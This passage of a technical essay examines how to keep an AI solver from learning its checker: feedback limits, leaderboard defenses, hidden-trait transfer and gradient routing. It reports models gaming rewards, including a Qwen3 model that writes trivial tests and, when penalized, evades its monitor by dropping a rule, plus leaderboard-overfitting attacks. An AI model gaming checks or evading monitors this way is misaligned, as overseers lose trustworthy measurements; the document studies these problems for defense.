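| Whole-number score from 0 to 100 | At most 6.7 |
| Pass or fail for each step | At most 20 |
| A teacher's grade for each token | On the order of 10,000 |

The last row describes on-policy distillation. The solver writes an answer, and a stronger model, the teacher, grades every token by how likely the teacher would have been to write it at that point. The grade is

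log π_teacher(token) − log π_solver(token),

so training discourages tokens that the solver finds likely and the teacher doesn't. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) illustrates this with a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan. The solver treated it as arithmetic and missed that the ice would melt. A verdict would have marked the answer wrong and left the solver to find out why. The teacher's grades penalized the phrases that led the solver astray, and left the wrong final answer alone because it followed from everything before it.

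Such detailed feedback greatly reduces the computation needed for training. In one experiment, the lab trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics by reinforcement learning, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original model. Distillation brought the copy to the teacher's level in fewer than ten steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning, and used 50 to 100 times less computation. In another test, the lab distilled from a single mathematics problem, with 5,120 graded answers to it, and the solver came close to the teacher's score on a competition benchmark. Limiting feedback therefore requires restricting the number of bits, not just the number of problems. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) also treats distillation as a practical way to save computation.

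The comparison makes distillation look slightly better than it is, because it leaves out the training of the teacher. How much the solver learns about the checker also depends on who the teacher is. If the teacher is the checker, the solver receives thousands of bits about the checker with every answer. If the teacher is an earlier solver that learned from 1,000 verdicts, its grades carry much information about the teacher but at most 1,000 bits about the checker's private items, because the teacher received no more than that.

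### What a limit guarantees

Capping the bits of feedback that reach the solver limits how far its score on the suite can differ from its true accuracy, the share it would pass of all the problems the suite could have included.

If the developer chose a solver without any feedback from the suite, and the suite's n items were drawn independently, then the solver's measured accuracy differs from its true accuracy by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²), by Hoeffding's inequality.

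Now suppose the suite sends back b bits in total. If everything else about the training is fixed in advance, the developer can end up with at most 2^b different solvers, one for each possible message. The chance that the score is off by more than ε for at least one of them is no more than the sum of the separate chances, which is at most 2^b × 2e^(−2nε²).

Setting this equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for ε gives the guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between measured and true accuracy is at most

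√[(b ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)].

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, use the same counting argument for scientists who test one hypothesis after another on the same data. It assumes nothing about how the scientist, or the solver, uses the feedback. For the suite of 10,000 problems and a 5% chance of failure, it gives these limits:

| Bits of feedback | Largest gap, in percentage points |
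|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | 18.7 |
| 10,000 | 58.9 |
| 1,000,000 | No useful limit |

The guarantee disappears at about 29,000 bits, when the permitted gap reaches 100 points. Keeping the gap within 5 points after a million bits would require a suite of about 139 million items.

A release gate uses very little of this allowance. If the developer submits twenty versions of the solver and learns only whether each one passes, the developer receives 20 bits and the gap stays within 3 points. This limit holds even if the developer adjusts their methods after each result, provided they see nothing else. Seeing the list of failed problems even once could give the developer more bits than all twenty verdicts.

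The bound describes the worst case, and actual damage is often much smaller. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* examined more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a website where entrants repeatedly test their models on the same hidden data. It compared the public rankings with final rankings based on fresh data and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. But most entrants were trying to build good models, whereas a training algorithm optimizes only the score and makes far more attempts. These results are therefore only mildly reassuring about a solver trained directly on the suite.

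### The Ladder

Competition organizers face the same problem in practice, because entrants want to know how they are doing and every score reveals something about the hidden answers. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that requires no skill at the task. The entrant submits random yes-or-no answers many times, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each item. Each kept submission is slightly better than chance on the scored items, and the vote combines these small advantages. In a simulation in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015), an attack of this kind on 1,000 items raised the score from 50% to about 80% within 1,000 submissions, although the entrant's answers would still be right only half the time on new items.

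Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, uses a step size η chosen by the organizer, say 5 percentage points. If a submission beats the entrant's best reported score by more than η, the Ladder reports the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats that previous best.

This saves bits because most submissions get the same uninformative reply. To write down the whole exchange, one needs to list only the rounds in which the score improved and the new score each time. There can be at most about 1/η improvements, since each raises the score by at least η and it can't exceed 100%. Blum and Hardt show that, after t submissions, the exchange fits into

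(1/η + 2) × log₂(4t/η)

bits. With η = 0.05, a thousand submissions come to about 358 bits. Reporting an exact score each time on 10,000 items could take 13,300. By the formula above, the Ladder keeps the gap within about 11 points, plus up to 5 for its own coarse steps, while exact scores would allow a gap of 68. A million submissions to the Ladder would raise the 11 points only to 14.

Blum and Hardt also ran the Ladder on 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality. It produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own system, with a few neighbouring places swapped among the top ten. The competition had little overfitting, so this test couldn't show much benefit, but it suggests that entrants would lose little useful information under the Ladder.

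The design has weaknesses, some of which carry over to a developer testing solvers:

- Blum and Hardt offered a version that sets its own step size by comparing each submission with the previous best. Zheng broke it by changing two answers at a time. When two submissions are nearly identical, the required improvement shrinks to almost nothing, so the attacker can tell whether each change helped.
- The guarantee applies to one account. Zheng proved a limit on the error that grows with the cube root of the number of accounts, and an entrant who opens a new one for every submission gets no protection from the Ladder at all. A team that gives each of fifty solver variants its own Ladder, then pools the results, has the same problem.
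- Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, found a way to keep the reports coming. An attacker who already knows the answers to some easy items can hold them back and release them gradually, so that each new random guess still looks like an improvement.

Hardt's refinement adds random noise to the comparison and to the reported score. In simulations, noise of about 3/√n, where n is the number of items in the suite, mostly defeated the new attack. For 10,000 items, that is 3 percentage points. As the suite grows, the Ladder's error shrinks as 1/n^0.4 with noise, compared with roughly 1/n^(1/3) without it, which is still slow. Zheng roughly estimates that the plain Ladder needs about a million items for scores accurate to one percentage point.

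Dwork and colleagues propose another method, Thresholdout, for developers who have training data as well as a private suite. It compares the solver's scores on the two. If the scores are close, it only confirms that to the developer; otherwise it gives a noisy score. The number of confirmations it can safely give grows exponentially with the size of the suite, so the main limit is on how many times it can report overfitting to a developer.

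### Gaps that all the items share

These guarantees concern accuracy as the checker would measure it on new items. If the suite's author never thinks of testing an empty list, another 10,000 problems by that author won't include one either. A solver that crashes on empty lists can then have a measured accuracy of 95% and a "true" accuracy of 95% in this sense, so the bound holds despite the bug.

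Limiting the bits of feedback also does little to stop a solver from discovering such a gap. A solver needs very little feedback to learn that the suite never penalizes crashes on empty lists, because the same fact applies to every problem, whereas learning the stored answers to 10,000 separate problems takes a lot. The arithmetic checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python" had this kind of flaw. Once a solver has produced the word a few times, a handful of verdicts is enough to show that it works.

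Limiting feedback hides the identity of the test items much better than it hides the checker's general habits. It does even less to stop a solver from learning to do the checker's job properly, because a real improvement carries over to new items, leaving no gap between scores on the test items and on new ones for the bound to restrict.

### How much a few bits can teach

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Toby Ord, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) gives a general reason to doubt that a solver can absorb much from such limited feedback. When a model learns to predict text, each token supplies up to about 16 bits of information early in training and perhaps 3 bits later. A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives a single verdict, and an agent on a long task may write a million. Reinforcement learning therefore provides between a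 thousand and a million times less information per token than learning to predict text.

Ord cautions that the figures are ceilings on what a model could learn, that some bits are worth more than others, and that much internet text has little value for any task. Finer scores could carry more information, though a reward stored as a 32-bit number would probably yield only a few useful bits. Ord's best guess is that reinforcement learning produces deep ability on the tasks developers train for, and less of the unexpected breadth that came from learning to predict text.

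According to a 2026 reply to this argument, the count is correct but its importance is overstated. Most of the bits in text prediction concern the exact wording of sentences, which rarely decides whether an answer is right, while a verdict is only about whether it is right. A model can improve sharply within a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, sometimes within ten, which would be very hard to explain if the number of bits were what mattered. Training the model to imitate its own successful answers gives it far more bits per attempt but usually helps less than reinforcement learning, as in Chaudhry's comparison of filtering with reward.

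The reply includes a concession that a few bits of feedback can't teach a model language, or any skill far from what it can already do. They work when earlier training has built the skill and the model only needs to use it more reliably. This is why developers often train a model on examples resembling the intended task before they start to reward it. On this view, what a solver can absorb from so little feedback depends mostly on what it already knew.

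### Thirteen trained numbers

Evidence for this view comes from *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, in which Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested how small a change to a model's weights could still improve its reasoning. They built on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. Even the smallest standard add-on for an eight-billion-parameter model has about three million parameters.

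Their method, TinyLoRA, works more like a set of dials. For each of the model's weight matrices, W, it computes

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ.

The matrices U, Σ and V describe the strongest directions in W, and the matrices P are random. All of these stay fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, which many weight matrices can share, so changing one number can shift weights throughout the model.

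Training 13 such numbers (26 bytes) with reinforcement learning raised a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, from 76% to 91%. With 120 numbers, the model reached 95%. When the same 13 numbers were trained to imitate worked solutions instead, it reached only 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that imitation has to fit every detail of the solutions into those few bytes, while a reward identifies the features that make an answer correct.

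Some of the 15-point gain may come from learning the answer format. Morris and colleagues also list the same untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K, a figure from other researchers' evaluation. That is 12 points above the starting score used to calculate the gain, which suggests that the prompt or the required answer format has a large effect. The results on harder problems are more persuasive. Across six sets of mathematics problems, training 13 numbers raised the average from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the improvement achieved when all 7.6 billion weights could change, which brought the average to 55.2%.

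Other results also suggest that the models already had the skills. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get most of the benefit. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many as Llama models, possibly because Qwen's earlier training had included similar problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model had the knowledge before this training, which changed only its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. They tested only mathematics, which models have usually practiced a lot in earlier training.

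### Bits received and bits stored

The 26 bytes measure storage, not feedback bandwidth. Thirteen numbers of 16 bits each can hold 208 bits, but to set them, the solver attempted 7,500 problems four times in each of three passes, and so received up to 90,000 bits of verdicts. The experiment shows that a very small change to the weights can be enough, but not that a developer could have found that change with only 208 bits of feedback.

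However, either number can go into the bound, which depends only on a limit on how many solvers could result. If the developer fixes everything except those 208 bits in advance, there are at most 2^208 possible solvers, no matter how much feedback they received. With n = 7,500 and a 5% chance that the bound fails, using the 90,000 bits received gives no guarantee, but using the 208 bits stored limits the gap between accuracy on the training problems and on new ones to about 10 percentage points. Trying seven learning rates and keeping the best, as Morris and colleagues did, adds fewer than 3 bits.

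Developers can also protect their test items by letting the solver see as many verdicts as it needs but limiting how much it can keep. The limit has to cover the solver's notes and any other memory, or the solver can store the answers there. Limiting the solver to a small weight change adds no computation at inference, since the developer can merge that change into the original weights. A written strategy can also be kept short enough to limit what it carries. In one recent experiment, an AI agent worked out how to train a language model, and a second agent matched the first one's performance from a 16-token description. At roughly 16 bits per token, that description holds about 256 bits, which is too little for many facts about individual test items.

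Limiting how much a solver can store is no better than limiting feedback at keeping it from using checking skills it already has. *LoRA Without Regret* reports that a Qwen3 model behaved much the same whether training used add-ons of different sizes or changed all its weights, and that this behaviour included backtracking and self-verification. The observation is based on the model's written reasoning and doesn't include a measurement of whether the checks caught errors. Still, it fits Lee and colleagues' finding that a model had components resembling its later verification circuit before reinforcement learning began. Morris and colleagues didn't test self-verification, but someone could do so with little effort by measuring verifier gain before and after training the 13 numbers.

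### Setting the limit

If the developer with 10,000 private problems wants a score accurate to within 5 points, the suite can return 66 bits of feedback. That is enough for 66 pass-or-fail decisions about versions of the solver or, used as training reward, for eight groups of eight attempts. A run with 320,000 verdicts, like the one in *LoRA Without Regret*, would need about 44 million private problems for the same accuracy. Limiting how much the solver can store instead makes ordinary training possible, but with 13 numbers the solver loses about a third of the improvement.

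Even 10 bits may be too many if the aim is to keep the solver from checking its own work. Suppose the developer writes 1,024 instructions for a frozen solver, one of which tells it to test each function on unusual inputs before answering. The developer tries them all on the private suite, and an automatic system reveals only which instruction scored best. That choice carries 10 bits, and the resulting score is accurate to within 2.3 points. If the testing instruction wins and the solver already knew how to test a function, it now does so on every request. The solver then does part of the suite's checking itself, even though the suite's items remain secret.

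Developers would probably accept a strict limit on feedback from a suite they hold back for measurement, because the limit makes the score more trustworthy and has almost no downside. They have much less reason to limit feedback from the checker they train on. Detailed feedback can cut the computation needed for training by a factor of 50 or more, and the solver may learn to check itself even without it.

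## Separate weights for solver and checker

Giving the solver and checker separate weights keeps training on one from directly changing the other. The solver can still learn about its checker from the verdicts, test reports and stored programs that reach it. A cap on feedback limits how much it can learn.

### Degrees of separation

Developers call several different arrangements "separate", and they differ in what the solver and checker have in common.

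| Arrangement | What the solver and checker share | What can pass between them |
|---|---|---|
| One model with two prompts | All their weights | Every update changes both jobs |
| Two fine-tuned copies of one base model | Starting weights and earlier training | Anything one learns from the other's outputs, including traits no reader can see there |
| Independently trained models | Much of their public training data, and sometimes text by the same older model | Anything one learns from the other's outputs, but hidden traits pass only weakly |
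| A model and an ordinary program, such as a test suite | The task description, and perhaps an author | Verdicts and reports |

Developers can reduce the memory the second arrangement needs by freezing the base model and training a small LoRA adapter for each role. The solver and checker can then share one copy of the base model in memory.

The last arrangement is the only one in which training cannot change the checker, because a test suite changes only when someone edits it. A language model may have written the tests, though, in which case the suite contains the model's misunderstandings.

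The third arrangement can be less independent than it looks. *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that a language model acting as a judge favours models trained on data produced by the judge itself, its parent, its descendant or another model in its family. A developer who buys a checker from another company may not know whose text it was trained on.

### Skills that pass through text

A solver can learn from its checker's text alone, even when the two have separate weights. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 as both teacher and checker for Qwen3-4B, without access to GPT-5.2's weights or token probabilities.

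For each mathematics problem, the teacher wrote four solutions and the student wrote eight. The teacher compared the two sets and drew up between four and twelve criteria, each with a weight. It then judged every student solution against each criterion, without seeing its own solutions again. The reward was

(total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria).

In one example, the weights of the grading criteria added up to 22. A partly correct solution met criteria worth 17 and scored 0.77 (17/22), while a solution with an invented derivation scored 0.23 (5/22).

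After this training, the student's accuracy rose from 24.2% to 65.0% on AIME 2024 and from 20.8% to 58.8% on AIME 2025. The detailed criteria contributed little to these gains, since the student still reached 62.5% on AIME 2024 when the teacher acted as an ordinary judge and gave each solution a single score.

In a second experiment, Hong and colleagues compared text criteria with token-by-token grades, using a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters as the teacher. Imitating the teacher's solutions raised the student's accuracy on AIME 2024 only to 26.7%. Having the teacher judge the student's own attempts worked much better. Token grades, which require access to the teacher's internal probabilities, raised accuracy to 47.9%, and criteria written in plain text, which do not, raised it to 63.3%.

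The student may already have known some of this mathematics. Hong and colleagues ran it with extended reasoning turned off, so the training may partly have restored habits the model shows when extended reasoning is on. The scores also measure only how well the student solves problems, so they can't be used to tell how much of the teacher's judgment it acquired.

A solver that reads a checker's comments during training probably absorbs less from the checker if the developer never distils the improved answers into it. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026), an agent could consult a stronger model during training but had to work alone in the tests. The full method, which trains the agent to reproduce unaided what it did after a consultation, produced an average success rate of 59.8%. Consultation and task rewards without that distillation step produced 47.5%.

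### Traits that no reader can see

Models fine-tuned from the same base model can also pass traits to each other through subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that has no apparent connection with it. For example, an experimenter tells a teacher model that it loves cats, asks it to continue lists of random numbers, and filters out any reply that contains anything other than numbers. A student from the same base model trains on the remaining lists and may then name the cat as its favourite animal.

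Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that this effect is fragile. They found that it was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared when all the weights could change. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the add-on can change each weight matrix. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in 12.9% with no system prompt. The rate before training was 8.9%.

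Five months later, Feng, Springer and colleagues corrected the result about rank in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026). Lower ranks need higher learning rates, and when the researchers tuned the learning rate for each rank, the effect weakened steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. After training on 25,800 lists, a student with a rank-1 LoRA add-on named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights could all change. Penalizing large weight changes also strengthened the effect, so it isn't peculiar to LoRA. Training on more distinct lists strengthened it as well. The transfer was weak between different base models.

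Putting the solver and checker in two small add-ons on a shared base separates them with the least extra memory. But if the solver trains on text from the checker, this setup also makes it easiest for it to pick up hidden traits. Testing the solver under a different prompt might not reveal such a trait.

A model can pass on a trait even if it writes nothing. In logit-linear selection, which Feng and colleagues also studied, a teacher selects from existing pairs of responses. Each pair has a preferred response r⁺ and a rejected one r⁻ to a prompt p. With s as the instruction that gives the teacher its bias, the pair's score is

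w = [log π(r⁺ | p, s) − log π(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log π(r⁺ | p) − log π(r⁻ | p)],

where π is the probability the teacher assigns to a response. The score is high if the bias makes the teacher lean further towards r⁺. A student that trains on the highest-scoring pairs can acquire the bias.

A checker that filters training data also selects among texts written by others, but it selects for correctness rather than for the pairs that best fit a bias, so any leak would presumably be weaker. These experiments concern preferences for things like animals, so they don't establish that a checker's blind spot, such as the missing test for an empty list, can pass to a solver this way.

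### Separate models with similar mistakes

Two models may fail on the same problems even if nothing passes between them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong pick the same wrong answer. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options, the models agreed on the wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

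Suppose a checker solves each problem itself and compares answers, and that it also fails on half of the questions the solver gets wrong. If the two models give the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, the checker accepts 30% of the solver's wrong answers. If their wrong answers matched only by chance, it would accept about 17%.

Choosing a checker from another company gives limited protection against shared errors. On the first set, after adjusting for accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on their errors only 2.2 percentage points more often than other pairs. Accuracy had a larger effect on that set: they estimate that two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree 13.5 points more often. On the second set, a shared company added 6.6 points, a shared architecture 7.6, and the same difference in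 accuracy about 5. One pair of models from different companies agreed on 99.87% of their joint errors, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions. Many models choose the same tempting wrong option, and if the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on a correct answer that is marked as an error, which would make them look more alike than they are. Agreement on multiple-choice answers is therefore only a rough guide to whether one model would accept another's faulty program.

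In the study that introduced verifier gain, Lu and colleagues directly measured how often checkers accept wrong answers. For strong reasoning models, the gain was close to zero when they checked their own answers, larger when they checked other models in the same family and largest across families. The pairings exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because a strong model checking other families meets many weaker solvers. Their accuracy has more room to rise, and their errors may be easier to spot. But Lu and colleagues also compared 108 cross-family pairs by how similar their written solutions were. The more similar the solutions, the more wrong answers the checker accepted and the smaller the gain. Developers can measure this similarity for their own two models before paying to run both.

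Checking improved results more on mathematics and logic puzzles than on questions of fact. To confirm a fact, a checker needs much the same knowledge as the solver, so a second model that never learned the fact can't help.

### A checker that can do the solver's job

Training a separate language model as a checker usually produces a second solver. In *Calibrated Reasoning*, Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B to read two solutions to a problem, explain their merits and rate each from 0 to 10. The mathematics training data came from only 628 questions, and a later stage added programming problems.

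The reward encourages the checker to give ratings that match the probability that a solution is right. A rating v is converted to a probability p = 0.1 + 0.08v, and the checker's reward is log p if the solution is right or log(1 − p) if it is wrong. A rating of 10 gives a reward of −0.11 for a right solution and −2.30 for a wrong one, while a rating of 5 gives −0.69 either way. For a solution with a 70% chance of being right, the best rating is 7.5, which gives p = 0.7.

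This made the model a useful checker. In one test, a larger Qwen model wrote two solutions first, and more only if the checker rejected both. It reached 77% on AIME 2025 with three-quarters as many tokens as majority voting.

Garg and colleagues then tested the checker on solving problems. It scored 0.78 on AIME 2024, compared with 0.77 for the original model, and 0.68 on AIME 2025, compared with 0.66. The differences are too small to show that learning to check improved its solving, but it had clearly kept its ability to solve problems. Chen and colleagues' models, trained only to judge, had similarly solved problems about as well as those trained to solve them.

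A developer who runs this checker beside the original Qwen3-8B could delete the original and use the checker for both solving and checking, without losing any performance on these benchmarks. Garg and colleagues look forward to integrated models that generate and verify, and joint training already improves both abilities in some experiments. But the benchmarks measure solving, so they wouldn't show whether the merged model accepts more of its own errors.

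Merging the solver and checker is harder if the checker can't write solutions. For example, the small model that Saad-Falcon and colleagues compressed from Weaver only predicts a score. A developer who wants to keep the roles separate has some reason to prefer such a checker, though it can't explain its verdicts.

### Small trained checkers

A separate checker can be smaller than the solver. In the study where they later trained a solver with a checker in the loop, Wu and Raghunathan also tried checkers of different sizes with a fixed eight-billion-parameter solver. They used problems that the solver alone got right less than 20% of the time. The table gives the solver's accuracy after repeated rounds of checking and revision.

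| Checker | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, untrained | 20.6% |
| 1.7 billion, trained | 21.7% |
| 4 billion, trained | 26.4% |
| 8 billion, trained | 27.4% |

Before training, neither of the smaller checkers did better than the solver checking itself. After training, the four-billion-parameter checker came within a point of one twice its size. The test had about 150 problems, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

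A small checker may still be able to judge a stronger solver by looking for flaws in its working, which doesn't always require solving the problem. Wu and Raghunathan's checkers learned to do this. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, however, judges underrated models more accurate than themselves, because a judge that compares a model's answer with its own marks a correct answer wrong if it can't reach that answer itself.

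Training the checker can also raise accuracy more than using a larger solver. On science questions that the solver had got right less than 20% of the time, a trained checker the same size as the solver raised accuracy from 11.5% to 42.4%. A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters scored 23.6% without a checker. The solver and checker together need far less memory than the large model, but repeated rounds of revision use up much of the computation they save.

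### Confining a skill to removable weights

Some researchers have tried to get the benefits of separation within one network by confining a skill to weights that a developer can delete. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) introduced the main method. In ordinary training, every example can adjust every weight. Gradient routing lets chosen examples adjust only a chosen part of the network, which the developer sets to zero after training.

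The method can work even when the developer labels only some of the relevant examples. Once the chosen part of the network has begun to specialize, it also handles similar unlabelled examples, which leaves less for the rest of the network to learn from them. Cloud and colleagues call this effect "absorption", which is different from a solver absorbing its checker.

Later studies applied routing to larger models and more realistic data. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and confined its knowledge of biology to separate weights. Routing slowed general learning by about 6%. After those weights were deleted, the model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to recover the knowledge, compared with 13 million for a standard method that suppresses knowledge after training. A model that had never seen the biology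 articles needed 85 million.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave one model four removable modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Training a separate model for each of the five combinations they tested took five times as much computation. The modules needed no extra training computation and added at most 10% to the active parameters in the layers that contained them. When every example was labelled, low-rank add-ons on a shared base did about as well. When only half were labelled, the modules had a clear advantage. On a removed subject, the modular model performed only as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for filtering or add-ons. The results held for models of up to five billion parameters.

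In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, the study closest to the problem of solvers and checkers, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to combine given numbers into a target value. The model wrote one function containing its answer and another to test it, and earned the reward if the answer passed that test. A monitor could detect trivial tests but no other way of gaming the reward.

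When Ward and colleagues reduced the reward for attempts the monitor flagged, the model stopped writing trivial tests. In about 26% of attempts, it instead removed the rule that each number may appear only once, and someone relying on the monitor would have thought the model was honest.

The GRAFT method does not change the reward. It adds two sets of weights to a frozen base model, one to keep and one to delete after training. Flagged attempts update only the deletable weights, while unflagged attempts update both sets. The model also does some training on a different programming task with the deletable weights switched off, so that it learns to work without them. During training, the full model wrote trivial tests in up to 38% of attempts. After deletion, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training. When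 the model had the same two sets of weights but flagged attempts were not routed to the deletable set, it still cheated in about 22% of attempts.

GRAFT probably works here because the full model already earns the full reward with trivial tests, so training doesn't push it toward tricks the monitor can't see. The monitor still influences the kept weights, however, because it filters flagged attempts out of their training data.

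Ward and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on records of coding agents. Half of the records contained cheating, and only a fifth of those were labelled. When a prompt told the finished model to cheat, it never did, while a model trained on perfectly filtered records cheated on about 30% of tasks. These results come from one training run per method and 99 tasks. Without such a prompt, the differences between most methods were small.

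The method has several known weaknesses:

- If the full model comes to cheat every time, it produces no honest attempts for the kept weights to learn from.
- Useful skills can end up in the weights marked for deletion. GRAFT often did worse on the intended task than a reduced reward did.
- The monitors in the reinforcement learning experiments were simple rules with blind spots that Ward and colleagues had chosen. A language model's mistakes are less orderly.
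- Roland and colleagues don't know whether later training, such as reinforcement learning, would undo the separation that their modules achieve.

None of these studies tried to confine the ability to check, which looks harder to confine than virology. A developer can label an article about viruses, but a solver's checking is scattered through its solutions and relies on the same knowledge as solving. For example, a model needs the rule for even-length lists both to write a median function and to spot a faulty one. Roland and colleagues warn that it may be impossible for any method to cleanly separate skills that overlap this much. Routing seems better suited to confining what a solver learns from a known gap in its checker, provided something can flag examples of that gap.

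### Paying for two models

Using the same weights for the solver and checker saves memory, but checking still takes computation because the model has to read each answer and write a judgment. Computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. If an eight-billion-parameter solver checks its own answers and each check involves about as much text as the attempt, switching to a separate four-billion-parameter checker halves the computation for checking and reduces the total by a quarter.

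Giving the checker its own weights takes more memory. At two bytes per weight, an eight-billion-parameter solver takes up 16 gigabytes. Adding a four-billion-parameter checker brings the total to 24 gigabytes, and adding one as large as the solver brings it to 32. On a phone or a single graphics card, the extra memory may rule out a separate checker. It matters much less for a large service, because the company already runs many copies of the solver and can assign machines to the checker in proportion to the work.

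A shared model can save computation by judging an answer in the same session, because it can reuse the work it did to read the problem and write the answer. But a fresh session often makes a checker more useful, as Konstantinou and colleagues found with tests written by a model that hadn't seen the faulty code.

The comparison should also count the errors caught. Suppose one answer in a hundred is wrong. A model that accepts 71% of its own wrong answers, the average that Jin and colleagues measured on medical images, catches 29% of them. If each check uses 1 unit, catching one error takes about 345 units. A smaller, separate checker that catches 60% of errors at 0.5 units per check needs about 83. The 60% is an assumption, and the advantage disappears if the two models' errors overlap too much.

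Developers are most likely to merge the solver and checker when both are full-size copies of one base model. They pay to maintain both, either model can do the other's job, and the two are likely to make the same errors. Merging them halves the memory needed, and a further check looks unnecessary when the merged model already checks its work as it writes. A small specialist checker is easier to justify, but someone has to retrain it as the solver improves. When a new general model is better at both solving and judging, a team in a hurry may use it for both.

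Test suites and proof checkers will probably stay separate from the solver because they have no weights to merge, although a developer can still stop running them. A checker is also likely to remain in use if a customer or outside evaluator runs its own model on the solver's answers, because the developer can't merge the two models and saves nothing when the check ends.
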